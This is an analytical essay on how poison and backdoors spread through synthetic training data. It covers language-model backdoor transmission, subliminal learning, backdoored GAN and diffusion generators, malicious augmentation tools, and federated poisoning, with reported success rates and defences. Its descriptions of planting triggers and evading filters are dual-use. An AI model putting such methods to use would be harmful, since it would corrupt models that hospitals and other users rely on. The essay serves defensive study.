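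Sampling from a language model differs because each sample answers a prompt, and most prompts have nothing to do with the poison. The sum $\sum_y w(y)s(y)$ still applies if $y$ stands for the subject of the prompt, $w(y)$ for how often people ask about that subject, and $s(y)$ for the chance that the answer contains the planted material. Liang and colleagues examined about 4.3 million queries from three public datasets, and at most 0.24% of the queries in any dataset concerned the planted topics they checked. Even if the model gave the planted answer to every one of those queries, that answer would appear in at most 0.24% of the synthetic text. Poisoning more of the training data can't raise this limit, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts.

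A GAN that takes only random numbers has no such protection. The developer draws those numbers from the same distribution in training and in use, so each kind of example appears about as often as the generator has learned to make it. Nobody has to ask for the poison. (An attacker who tampers with the generator's weights can instead tie bad output to random inputs that users almost never draw, but poisoned records alone don't normally do this.)

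In a conditional GAN, the label serves as the prompt, but there are far fewer labels than possible prompts. A digit generator has ten, and a developer building a training set will request all of them. The intensive-care generator of Hyland and colleagues took seven yes-or-no labels, which allow 128 combinations. An attacker could tie the poison to one rare combination, so that it would appear only when somebody requested that combination. This would help hide the poison but also reduce the number of poisoned samples that reach the warning system.

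An attacker can also overcome the protection that ordinary prompts give language models. Liang and colleagues designed an attack whose planted text appears in answers to unrelated questions. In most of their backdoor tests, it raised the poisoned share of the synthetic text above 50%, although only 2% of the first model's training set was poisoned. The second model then became about as vulnerable as the first. The change often made the backdoor less effective on the first model, though combining the old and new methods largely avoided this. The low transmission of older attacks therefore does not guarantee safety from an attacker who expects developers to train on synthetic text.

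### Subliminal learning

In every attack described so far, the synthetic data contain some visible or measurable trace of the poison. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the data look unrelated to what the second model learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining numbers and afterwards sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

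Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same weights, or from closely matched ones. A small change to those weights can affect both the model's choice of numbers and its choice of animal. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights tend to change in a similar way, so it also acquires the preference for cats. Training on the same numbers doesn't produce that change in a student with different starting weights.

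Researchers have since disagreed about how serious this is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and takes less compute. The effect was weak if that addition was too small or too large. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each question. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions were the same as in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. The model's original rate was 8.9%.

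*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer a backdoor as well as a preference, but that success depends heavily on the exact set-up. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a modified attack that worked regardless of which model produced the data or trained on it, so the two models don't need to share a starting model. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The original effect seems fragile, but an attacker can evidently develop it into a more robust attack.

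A typical GAN pipeline doesn't meet the original condition, because the generator creates synthetic patients and the warning system classifies them, so the two networks have different designs and no common starting weights. Generative replay comes closer, because an old classifier labels the generated examples for a new one. Suppose the hospital suspects that its warning system has a backdoor and trains a replacement from the same downloaded starting model, but lets the old system label the synthetic patients. The two systems then share starting weights, and some of the old one's behaviour might pass to the new one through labels that all look reasonable. This is a conjecture, since the evidence above comes from language models. Labels from doctors, or from a system the hospital trusts, would avoid the risk.

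## Generators that carry a hidden backdoor

A supplier who publishes a ready-made generator has far more control than most of the attackers described so far, who could change only the generator's training records and had to hope that it would reproduce them. The supplier chooses the training data, the loss and the final weights, and can test the generator before anybody downloads it.

### Why people download generators

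Rawat and colleagues assume that a company downloads a generator because it lacks the data, hardware or skills to train one. Such a company would also struggle to check the generator or build a replacement.

The imaginary hospital would have many generators to choose from. *medigan* (2022) describes a free Python library of ready-made generators for medical images, which is open to contributions from outside researchers. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. ControlNet is an add-on that steers a diffusion model with an outline or a pose. Anyone can upload a version, with little or no verification.

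Attackers already target this supply chain. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that security researchers found manipulated models on the site that opened a connection letting an attacker control the user's computer. According to The Next Web (2026), attackers compromised a widely used Python package, LiteLLM, in March 2026, potentially exposing 500,000 credentials. In July 2026 an automated AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems, though ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) says initial findings showed no evidence of changes to public models.

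None of these reports describes a backdoor in a generator's weights. Such a backdoor would be harder to find than malicious code in a file, which a security scanner can look for, because it consists only of slight changes to the weights.

A malicious supplier's two main options are a generator that behaves normally until it receives a secret input and one whose ordinary samples implant a backdoor in every model trained on them.

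### A generator with a secret input

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) built the first backdoored GAN. Their trigger was a single number in the generator's random input $z$, set to −100. Ordinary draws almost always fall between −4 and 4, so a normal user would never produce the trigger by accident. When the trigger is present, the generator produces images from a distribution the attacker chose.

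They trained the generator against two discriminators. One, $D$, compares its ordinary output with the real data. The other, $D_{bd}$, compares its triggered output with the attacker's images. The generator tries to maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

where $z_{bd}$ is an input containing the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored GANs were about as good as clean ones. FID was 0.8% worse on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10 and on faces. The two distributions didn't need to be related, either. One generator produced small colour photographs on ordinary inputs and handwritten digits on triggered ones.

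This attack requires the original training data and control of the whole training run. Rawat and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can do without both by starting from a finished generator that somebody else trained. They describe the attacker's two aims as stealth, meaning normal output on normal inputs, and fidelity, meaning the right target on the secret input. The loss has a term for each:

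$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|_2^2}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\|G^*(z^*) - x^*\|_2^2}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

$G$ is the clean generator, $G^*$ is the backdoored copy, $z^*$ is the secret input and $x^*$ is the target image. Here $\lambda$ is a weight, not the synthetic share of a training set. The stealth term is zero if the copy matches the original on every ordinary input.

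The two aims hardly conflict, because a network with millions of weights can change its output at one point while leaving its other outputs almost unchanged. The attack was effective for any $\lambda$ from 1 to 100. Poisoning the training data worked much worse. At least 10% of the training images had to be copies of the target, which made training unstable and the attack easy to notice.

Rawat and colleagues tested three versions of their attack. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch, using the normal GAN loss as its stealth term. ReD retrains the weights of a finished generator. ReX keeps those weights unchanged and adds new neurons. The target was a cartoon devil's face, hidden in a generator of MNIST digits. The last two columns of the table give squared distances from that target, so a small number means the inspection found it.

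| Generator | FID | Closest of 1 million random samples | Closest image found by a directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.68 | 1,820 | 821 |
| BAAAN | 9.71 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| TrAIL | 7.88 | 882 | 0.10 |
| ReD | 7.04 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 6.98 | 1,814 | 816 |

ReD and ReX had a slightly better FID than the clean generator, but the difference is probably noise. FID is computed on ordinary samples, so it can't detect a backdoor that never appears in them.

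### What inspection catches

The simplest backdoor adds a branch to the network that runs a second generator when the input is the secret one and the clean generator otherwise. It achieves both aims perfectly, and no amount of ordinary sampling will expose it, but anyone who inspects the network's structure will notice the extra branch. A customer who can only request samples over the internet can't inspect the structure, so Rawat and colleagues consider access to the weights essential.

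Inspecting the weights also exposed ReX on the small image generators, because its new neurons have no connections to the old ones, which leaves conspicuous blocks of zeros. Inspection didn't expose the attack on StyleGAN, the large face generator, in which Rawat and colleagues hid a picture of a stop sign. They enlarged the network by about 18%, and the weights in the new layer looked normal. The attack took less than a day on one GPU, a small fraction of the time needed to train StyleGAN, and changed pixel values in ordinary images by an average of just over 2%.

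The directed search starts from a random $z$ and adjusts it step by step to bring the output closer to the target. It found the devil's face in three of the four backdoored MNIST GANs but failed on ReX, perhaps because the separate neurons gave the search too little signal to follow. A modified search did better but required the defender to know which weights the attacker had added. For StyleGAN, this kind of search seemed to be the only way left to find the backdoor.

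These successes also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the testers knew exactly which image to look for. A hospital would not know what a malicious supplier had hidden. It could search for unusual outputs in general, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the generator had no backdoor.

### Why random sampling misses the trigger

A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so inputs very close to $z^*$ also produce outputs similar to the target. Rawat and colleagues prove that if $z^*$ lies within the normal input range and the target is clearly different from the real data, a random sample has some chance of revealing the backdoor, but that chance can be extremely small.

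Suppose a crude backdoor produces a suspicious image whenever every number in the generator's input is positive. Each number is positive half the time, so a random input of $d$ numbers triggers the backdoor with probability $2^{-d}$. Generators commonly use 128 numbers, which makes the probability about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Even a million samples would almost certainly include no suspicious images, and a real backdoor covers a far smaller region of inputs.

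The same calculation shows that a backdoor too rare for inspectors to find is also too rare to poison a retraining set. If each sample has probability $p$ of showing the target, a set of $N$ samples contains $Np$ of them on average. For the hospital's 50,000 synthetic patients and the badly made backdoor, that is about $10^{-34}$, so the warning system would almost certainly never train on the attacker's target.

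The exception is an attacker who can influence or predict the random numbers. A computer calculates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out every $z$ in advance. Rawat and colleagues warn that a supplier could publish example code with a fixed seed, as StyleGAN's developers did for convenience, and use one of the resulting inputs as the trigger. This is technically possible because ReD and ReX worked about as well with ordinary-looking triggers as with extreme ones.

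One planted sample among 50,000 would usually do little harm, although a single image was enough in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish attack, under conditions that favoured the attacker. A supplier could also plant more than one. Rawat and colleagues gave the same drum sound ten different triggers in a test on a piano music generator. Choosing a fresh seed defeats this attack and takes no extra effort. Rawat and colleagues also advise being suspicious if a supplier specifies an unusual distribution for the random numbers.

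A fresh seed doesn't keep the trigger out if the generator also takes images as input, because the trigger can be in an image. Lapid and Dubin demonstrated this on diffusion models by training ControlNet on data that paired guiding images containing a small logo with explicit pictures. With 1% of 1,000 training images poisoned, the attack worked on about 90% of triggered inputs from ImageNet. On faces, it worked on 64% or 98%, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. A developer who used such a tool to make variations of photographs from outside sources could bring in the trigger with them.

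Rawat and colleagues argue that a secret-input backdoor is harmful even if nobody activates it. A company that discovered one might have to withdraw every model trained using the generator unless it could show that no target image had been in the training data. This is a real commercial risk, but it is much easier to manage if the company has kept the synthetic dataset and can search it for the target.

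### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Ordinary inputs don't activate a secret-input backdoor, so a developer can try to remove it by keeping only the generator's behavior on those inputs. Rawat and colleagues tried this in two ways on the small MNIST GANs.

Pruning switches off the neurons that are least active on ordinary inputs. When Rawat and colleagues switched off half the neurons in one layer, the TrAIL, ReD and ReX generators produced a badly distorted target, and ordinary digits changed little. The BAAAN generator still produced its target. Distillation trains a new generator to copy the old one on ordinary inputs. The new generator never receives the secret input, so it cannot learn the target. Distillation removed the target from all four generators, but it altered ordinary digits more than pruning did and needs much more computing power. Rawat and colleagues call the success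 moderate and doubt that distillation is practical for a generator as large as StyleGAN.

Research on defences has gone further for diffusion models. *Elijah* (2023) reconstructs a trigger from the suspect model and uses it to detect and remove the backdoor. The method worked even though the reconstructed trigger usually differs from the attacker's. Even so, *BackdoorDM* (2025) found only a few defences for diffusion models, and explains that those designed for classifiers can't be applied to them directly.

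All of these methods rely on a difference between ordinary and triggered behaviour. If the ordinary samples are poisoned, a distilled copy will probably learn to produce poisoned samples too.

### Ordinary samples that teach a backdoor

In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a generator with a hidden backdoor. They started with DAGAN, which makes new variations of a real image. The training program gives each variation the label of the original because DAGAN is supposed to keep the class the same.

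The backdoored generator returns wrong images for one class. When it receives a handwritten 1, it sometimes returns a 0 with a small pattern added, and the program labels this image "1". The classifier learns to classify a 0 with the pattern as a 1. The attacker never sees the classifier or touches the original dataset, and reading the tool's code doesn't reveal the backdoor because it is in the generator's weights.

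Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the tool changes no labels, but a reviewer who saw the generated images would disagree, since some labelled "1" are obviously zeros. The researchers argue that few people would look at the images, because they usually go straight from the generator to the classifier.

The table gives their results for different trigger proportions, meaning the share of images in the chosen class that the generator turns into triggered images. The Omniglot test used only 50 characters, a small part of the collection.

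| Dataset | Trigger proportion | Accuracy on clean images | Change (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No GAN | 99.25% | – | 0% |
| MNIST | 25% | 75.91% | −23.34 | 38.60% |
| MNIST | 50% | 83.30% | −15.95 | 99.65% |
| MNIST | 75% | 60.33% | −38.92 | 85.12% |
| Omniglot | No GAN | 84.14% | – | 0% |
| Omniglot | 25% | 53.10% | −31.04 | 73.33% |
| Omniglot | 50% | 29.66% | −54.48 | 53.33% |
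| Omniglot | 75% | 26.21% | −57.93 | 100.00% |

The best MNIST attack almost always worked, but the classifier's error rate on clean digits rose from under 1 in 100 to 1 in 6. The Omniglot classifiers were much worse. Their success rates are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that they were measured on very few test images, so the differences between them may not be meaningful.

Rance and colleagues suggest that the attack is too demanding for DAGAN, which learns to vary an image without needing to identify what it shows. To carry the backdoor, it has to recognise a 1 and then draw a 0 from scratch. That may explain part of the loss, but the loss is measured against a classifier that used no GAN. Separating the backdoor's effect from the damage done by augmentation would also require a comparison with a classifier trained on a clean DAGAN's images.

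### How a loss of accuracy could go unnoticed

A developer who tested the MNIST classifier on real digits with and without the augmentation tool would see accuracy fall by 16 points and stop using the tool. The hospital would probably notice too, because it has an older warning system to compare with the new one.

The loss is easier to miss without such a comparison. An outside researcher who receives only synthetic data may expect a large loss anyway, like the 30 points that Ravuri and Vinyals measured with a GAN that had no backdoor. Testing on generated images could also hide the problem, since the test set would contain the same mislabelled zeros as the training set. On a new task with few real examples, the developer may not know what accuracy to expect.

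These are fairly careless ways to develop a model, and I expect a competent team would catch this attack. Other attacks reduce accuracy much less. Rance and colleagues also tested a tool that rotates some MNIST digits by 45 degrees and relabels them as zeros. The classifier then labeled 99.97% of rotated digits as zeros, while its accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.10 points. But the tool has to change labels, and anyone who reads its code can see that.

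A third tool leaves both the images and the labels looking normal. It is based on AugMix, which blends random transformations of an image. The malicious version chooses the settings that would normally be random, so that the images push the classifier's weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned images would. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of up to 95.77% and reduced accuracy by 4.73 percentage points.

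With a diffusion model, the developer may see an improvement instead of a loss. *Data-Chain Backdoor* trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after adding faint stripes to every picture in one class. The pictures the model generated for that class showed the right object with the right label, but also carried the stripes. A classifier then trained on equal numbers of real and generated pictures put 99.61% of striped test pictures in the attacker's class.

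The classifier trained with pictures from the backdoored diffusion model was 94.20% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 93.8% for one trained without generated pictures. A developer who compared the two would conclude that the generated pictures had helped. A clean diffusion model would have helped slightly more, giving 94.53%, but the developer would need one of the same design to discover this. The attack reduces accuracy so little because the stripes appear in only one class and don't prevent the classifier from learning what the object looks like.

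The attack was weaker when only half of that class carried the stripes (76.30%), and triggers with finer detail were also less effective. Training a high-resolution diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also modified Stable Diffusion, which took about an hour. The stripes worked on 63.7% of test pictures from ten ImageNet classes. A finer trigger worked on only 2.5% at first, and on 46.5% after they redesigned the trigger and the training loss.

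Two defences were tested on the resulting classifiers. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, but no setting stopped the attack while keeping accuracy high. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that pushes pictures into each class and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It did not detect the backdoor.

### A trigger in the latent features

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies small datasets, where generated images are most useful. It uses a tool based on Stable Diffusion to make four new images from each real one. The attacker poisons some of the new images, so that 20% of all the training images in one class carry the trigger.

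Older clean-label attacks, which alter pixels, mostly became weaker when Xiang and colleagues applied them to generated images. The average success rate across six datasets fell from 22.70% to 7.86% for COMBAT, a method from 2024, and from 25.31% to 18.35% for Narcissus.

Their explanation starts from the way a clean-label backdoor works. A poisoned picture of an airplane has the correct label, so the classifier could learn from the airplane and ignore the trigger. It is more likely to learn the trigger if the trigger also makes the airplane hard to recognise. Xiang and colleagues measure this by

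$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[g_c(x + P(x))\right]$$

where $x$ is a picture of the target class $c$, $P(x)$ is the change made by the trigger, and $g_c$ is a clean classifier's confidence in the correct class. A lower $M$ means that the trigger hides the object better, and it tightens a mathematical upper limit on the attacker's error. With older attacks, $M$ was 0.33 on real pictures from ten ImageNet classes and 0.45 on generated ones.

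This can't be the whole explanation. On photographs of pets, $M$ rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. On the ImageNet pictures, the new attack had a higher $M$ (0.38) than older attacks had on real pictures (0.33), but succeeded much more often.

The new attack puts its trigger in the latent features, the compressed description of an image that Stable Diffusion works on before turning it into pixels. It slightly changes those features partway through generation, and the remaining steps blend the change into the picture. The attacker chooses the change using a stand-in classifier, which has the same design as the victim's in the main tests.

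| Dataset | Classes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (sample) | 10 | 98.27% |
| CelebA faces (sample) | 8 | 97.56% |
| ImageNet (sample) | 10 | 72.44% |
| Pets | 37 | 69.12% |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 53.15% |
| Cars | 196 | 39.91% |

The average success rate was 71.74%, 46.43 percentage points above the best older method. Average accuracy on clean images changed by only 0.03 points. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weak result on Cars to its 196 classes, and success does tend to fall as the number of classes rises. A backdoor that works two times in five could still be very useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

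The size of the improvement depends partly on how poorly the older methods did in this setting. COMBAT succeeded on 10.77% of pictures in the small CIFAR-10 sample, even without generated images. *Data-Chain Backdoor* used the full dataset and poisoned a larger share of it. In its experiments, COMBAT succeeded on 97.72% of real pictures, and on 75.03% after the trigger had passed through a diffusion model. The faint stripes didn't weaken at all. Generated data can therefore carry older triggers when the attacker has enough data and control.

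When the victim's classifier had a different design from the stand-in, the attack's success rate ranged from 50% to 98%. The attacker would presumably also have to process each input with a diffusion model to add the trigger, which is harder than sticking a patch on an object. This limits the attack to cases where the attacker can submit a digital file.

Xiang and colleagues tested three defences:

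- DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean training images, lowered the success rate by 16 to 21 points. It was still 51% on the ImageNet sample and about 80% on the other two datasets tested.
- Neural Cleanse failed to flag the backdoored classifier on any of the three.
- Twenty people looked at groups of five images and tried to pick out the poisoned one. They were wrong 80.22% of the time, and guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

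### Whether a GAN could do the same

The strongest of these results come from diffusion models. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that most evidence for backdoors spreading through generated data still comes from diffusion, and that it is unclear whether the findings transfer to flow models. The same caution applies to GANs. The most direct evidence for GANs is the DAGAN experiment, in which the attack severely reduced accuracy.

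A GAN version of the striped-picture attack would probably work better than the DAGAN attack, because the generator wouldn't have to produce images of the wrong object. Chen and colleagues' finding that GANs tend to omit triggers is only weak reassurance here. A supplier can put the trigger in every image of a class, so a GAN that omitted it would no longer match its training data. The supplier can also check the samples before publishing the generator and keep training until the trigger appears.

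## Poison supplied by outside contributors

A hospital that guards its patient records and trains its own generator is protected from the attackers described so far. But it may still accept outside material each time it retrains, such as synthetic patient records from a partner, model updates from other hospitals in a joint project, or ratings of how realistic generated records look. Anyone who supplies that material can influence the next model without access to anything the hospital stores.

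### A GAN trained to do damage

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a GAN whose samples look like ordinary records but damage a classifier trained on them. They called it pGAN. The attacker chooses a class, such as the digit 5, and gives every sample that label. Three networks train in turn:

- The discriminator learns to tell genuine 5s from poison.
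- A classifier, standing in for the victim's, learns from a mixture of genuine digits of every class and poison.
- The generator learns to fool the discriminator and to increase the classifier's loss on the poison.

The combined objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C}\; \alpha\, V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C,G)$$

where $V$ is the usual conditional GAN objective and $W$ is the classifier's training loss with a minus sign in front, so maximising $W$ just means training the classifier normally. If $\lambda$ is the poisoned share of the classifier's training data and $\ell_C$ its loss on one example, then

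$$W(C,G) = -\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z[\ell_C(G(z))] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ell_C(x)]\big)$$

Only the first term depends on the generator, so the generator does best with samples that the classifier still gets wrong after training on them, such as a "5" that looks a lot like a 3. The objective does not directly measure damage to genuine digits. That damage occurs because the classifier moves its boundary to fit the poison, which leaves some genuine 3s on the wrong side.

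The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between how much damage the poison does and how hard it is to detect. When $\alpha$ is 1, pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN and its samples are not designed to cause harm. When $\alpha$ is 0, nothing keeps the samples close to real data. In a small test with two overlapping clouds of points, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2 moved the poison towards the overlap, where it still passed for genuine data. Lowering it to 0 put the poison far from both the overlap and the genuine points.

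Muñoz-González and colleagues tested pGAN on 3s and 5s from MNIST and on sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, two pairs of similar classes. Before training, a filter removed examples unusually far from trusted examples of the same class. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 40% of the training set poisoned, the error on MNIST rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The error on Fashion-MNIST started at 4.75% and rose less. Higher values of $\alpha$ raised the error less on both datasets.

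On MNIST, the filter was counterproductive for every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more. It rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine digits because the generator rarely produced unusual samples. At the hospital, a filter like this could discard the records of real patients with unusual readings and keep the partner's poison.

When 40% of the training set was poisoned, 80% of the images labelled "5" were poison, because the poison replaced genuine 5s and the two classes were equal in size. When the training set included all ten digits, the attack needed a much smaller share. Poisoning 4% of the set raised the share of 3s misread as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. But if the poison again replaced genuine 5s, it still made up about 40% of the images labelled "5". A partner could most easily supply such a large share of a class if the class were rare.

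More training data also weakened the general attack. With the poisoned share fixed at 20%, the gap between poisoned and clean classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

### Joining a shared training project

Hospitals that can't share records can still train a model together through federated learning. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns the updated model. The server averages the returned models, usually as $\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is hospital $i$'s model and $w_i$ is its weight in the average, and then starts another round. No records leave a hospital, so the server can't check what each model was trained on.

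Each participant can also learn something about the others' data from the shared model. A classifier trained on everyone's digits can score a generator's attempts at a 6, and those scores can be used to train the generator to produce a recognisable 6. A participant who has few 6s can therefore generate imitations, label them "0" and train on them. PoisonGAN, an attack from 2020, uses a similar method, with a discriminator initialised from the shared model.

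Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, built a different attack, VagueGAN, as well as a defence against it. VagueGAN trains on the attacker's own local data and deliberately makes blurred, noisy copies with their original labels. The malicious participant trains on these instead of the real data. Its objective adds a "suppression factor" $\kappa$ to the usual one:

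$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log((1+\kappa)D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z)))]$$

Sun and colleagues argue that the best generator under this objective has the distribution $p_g = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,p_{\text{data}}$. That can't be right, because the probabilities would add up to less than 1 (two thirds at their usual setting of $\kappa = 0.2$). Writing $D'$ for $(1+\kappa)D$ turns their objective back into the original GAN objective, so the best generator still copies the data exactly. The noise must come from imperfect training, and they recommend stopping at about half the number of passes needed for the output to settle. In practice, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.4 did make the attack more damaging and easier to detect.

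The main experiments had 60 participants, and the server picked ten of them at random in each of 200 rounds. The table gives the shared classifier's accuracy when every participant had a similar mix of data. Mini-ImageNet is a small version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset | No attack | VagueGAN, 5% malicious | VagueGAN, 30% malicious | Heavy random noise, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
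| MNIST | 98.73% | 98.61% | 97.46% | 98.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97% | 87.34% | 84.77% | 85.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.28% | 74.94% | 71.93% | 73.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71% | 51.53% | 39.38% | 48.58% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25% | 46.12% | 29.35% | 36.17% |

The attack did a lot of damage on hard tasks but little on easy ones. Adding random noise to real images did much of the same damage without a GAN, but it was easier to detect. In a smaller test on Fashion-MNIST, four of the 20 participants were malicious. An existing defence that looks for outlying models caught an average of 3.5 of the four when they used heavy noise, but only 0.6 when they used VagueGAN.

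The new defence relies on the fact that a participant who trains on the same GAN output every round returns unusually similar models. The server compresses each returned model to two numbers, treats them as a point on a plane, and collects these points for 80 rounds. It then measures where each participant's points are centred and how widely they spread. In one run, the average distance from the centre was between 0.92 and 1.35 for the four attackers and between 3.29 and 8.33 for everyone else.

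On average, this defence found 3.9 of four VagueGAN attackers and 5.8 of six. With six attackers, accuracy returned to 87.89%, almost the same as with no attack. The server had removed the attackers without replacing their data, so the poison must have caused nearly all of the earlier loss of accuracy on this dataset.

The server has to compare the participants with at least one that it knows to be honest, though it can act as that participant if it has some data. Detection also depends on the cut-off. In the run just described, removing everyone whose abnormality score was more than three times the median would have caught all four attackers and nobody else, while a cut-off of twice the median would also have removed an honest participant. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker who varies the GAN may escape detection. Generating a fresh batch of poison for every round might be enough,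 and would take very little computation once the GAN was trained.

### One bad member can spoil a shared GAN

Hospitals can also use federated learning to train the generator itself. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2023) simulates four hospitals doing this with photographs of skin lesions and with chest X-rays. Each hospital keeps its discriminator private and shares its generator, which the server averages with the others.

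One malicious hospital pasted the same small patch into the corner of all its images. Its discriminator soon learned to identify real images by the patch, which generated images lacked. This made the task trivial, so the hospital's generator stopped receiving useful feedback. The generator's bad weights then entered the average and degraded every hospital's images. Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack, although it ruins the generator rather than planting hidden behaviour in it.

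They measured the damage with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look. A patch covering 1.6% of each image raised the average score from 0.70 to 1.04 for skin images and from 0.40 to 0.63 for X-rays. The generated images were too distorted to show the signs of disease.

Their defence, FedDetect, uses the loss that each hospital reports for its generator:

1. After ten warm-up rounds, the server runs an outlier detector on the reported losses.
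2. If it flags fewer than half of the hospitals, it adds one to the count $c_i$ of each flagged hospital.
3. It multiplies that hospital's weight in the average by $d^{\,c_i}$, with $d$ set to 0.9 for skin images and 0.8 for X-rays.
4. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

The penalty grows quickly. With $d = 0.9$, ten flags multiply a hospital's weight by $0.9^{1+2+\dots+10} = 0.9^{55}$, or about 0.003, relative to a hospital never flagged. FedDetect lowered the average LPIPS score to 0.73 for skin images and 0.41 for X-rays, close to the scores without an attack. With a general robust averaging method, the scores were 1.00 and 0.79.

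Jin and Li also trained classifiers on real images plus 1,000 generated ones per class. With 500 real skin images per class, accuracy was 73% without generated images and 80% with images from the defended GAN. With more than 200 real images per class, adding images from the attacked GAN lowered accuracy. The size of the benefit from the defended GAN is doubtful, however, because the GAN appears to have been trained on the classifier's test X-rays. The four hospitals' shares of the X-rays add up to all 5,856 images in the collection. The same leak may have affected the skin images.

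FedDetect also assumes that hospitals report their losses honestly. Jin and Li justify this by supposing that trusted hardware runs the training, so an attacker can change only the images. A hospital that could lie about its loss could easily evade the defence. The defence could also penalise honest hospitals. The four hospitals in the experiment had similar data, but a real children's hospital might report unusual losses because its patients are unusual. The server would then reduce that hospital's influence, and the shared generator would learn less about children.

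### Steering the generator with ratings

An outsider who supplies no data can still influence retraining by choosing which generated samples the owner keeps. For example, the image service Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when a generator retrains repeatedly on samples chosen this way.

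They give each sample $x$ a reward $r(x)$, which measures how much users like it. A user who sees $K$ samples picks each one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $K$ is large and the next generator perfectly learns the chosen samples, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Samples that users like more than average become more common each round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises to the highest value available and its variance falls to zero, so in the end users like every remaining sample equally.

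Suppose half of the hospital's generated patients are textbook cases and half are unusual but realistic, and doctors are twice as likely to pick a textbook case. The ratio of textbook to unusual cases then doubles every round. After ten rounds, only one patient in 1,025 is unusual, although no doctor meant to remove them. Choosing from shorter lists slows this down but leads to the same result.

Ferbach and colleagues trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly retrained it on the generated images that a classifier rated most like airplanes. Within ten rounds, the model produced almost nothing but airplanes. In another test, they favoured images of any class that the classifier was confident about, but the classes still became uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training weight, the classes stayed roughly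 equal.

### Malicious ratings

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Let $\varphi$ be the share of malicious users and $\tilde r$ the reward that their choices follow. For large $K$, their model implies that one round changes the average of $e^r$, the honest users' measure, by

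$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term can't be negative. If the tastes of malicious and honest users are positively correlated, the second can't be negative either, and Wei and Zhang prove that the generator still moves towards what honest users like. A negative correlation removes that guarantee, but the attack may still fail because the first term may outweigh the second.

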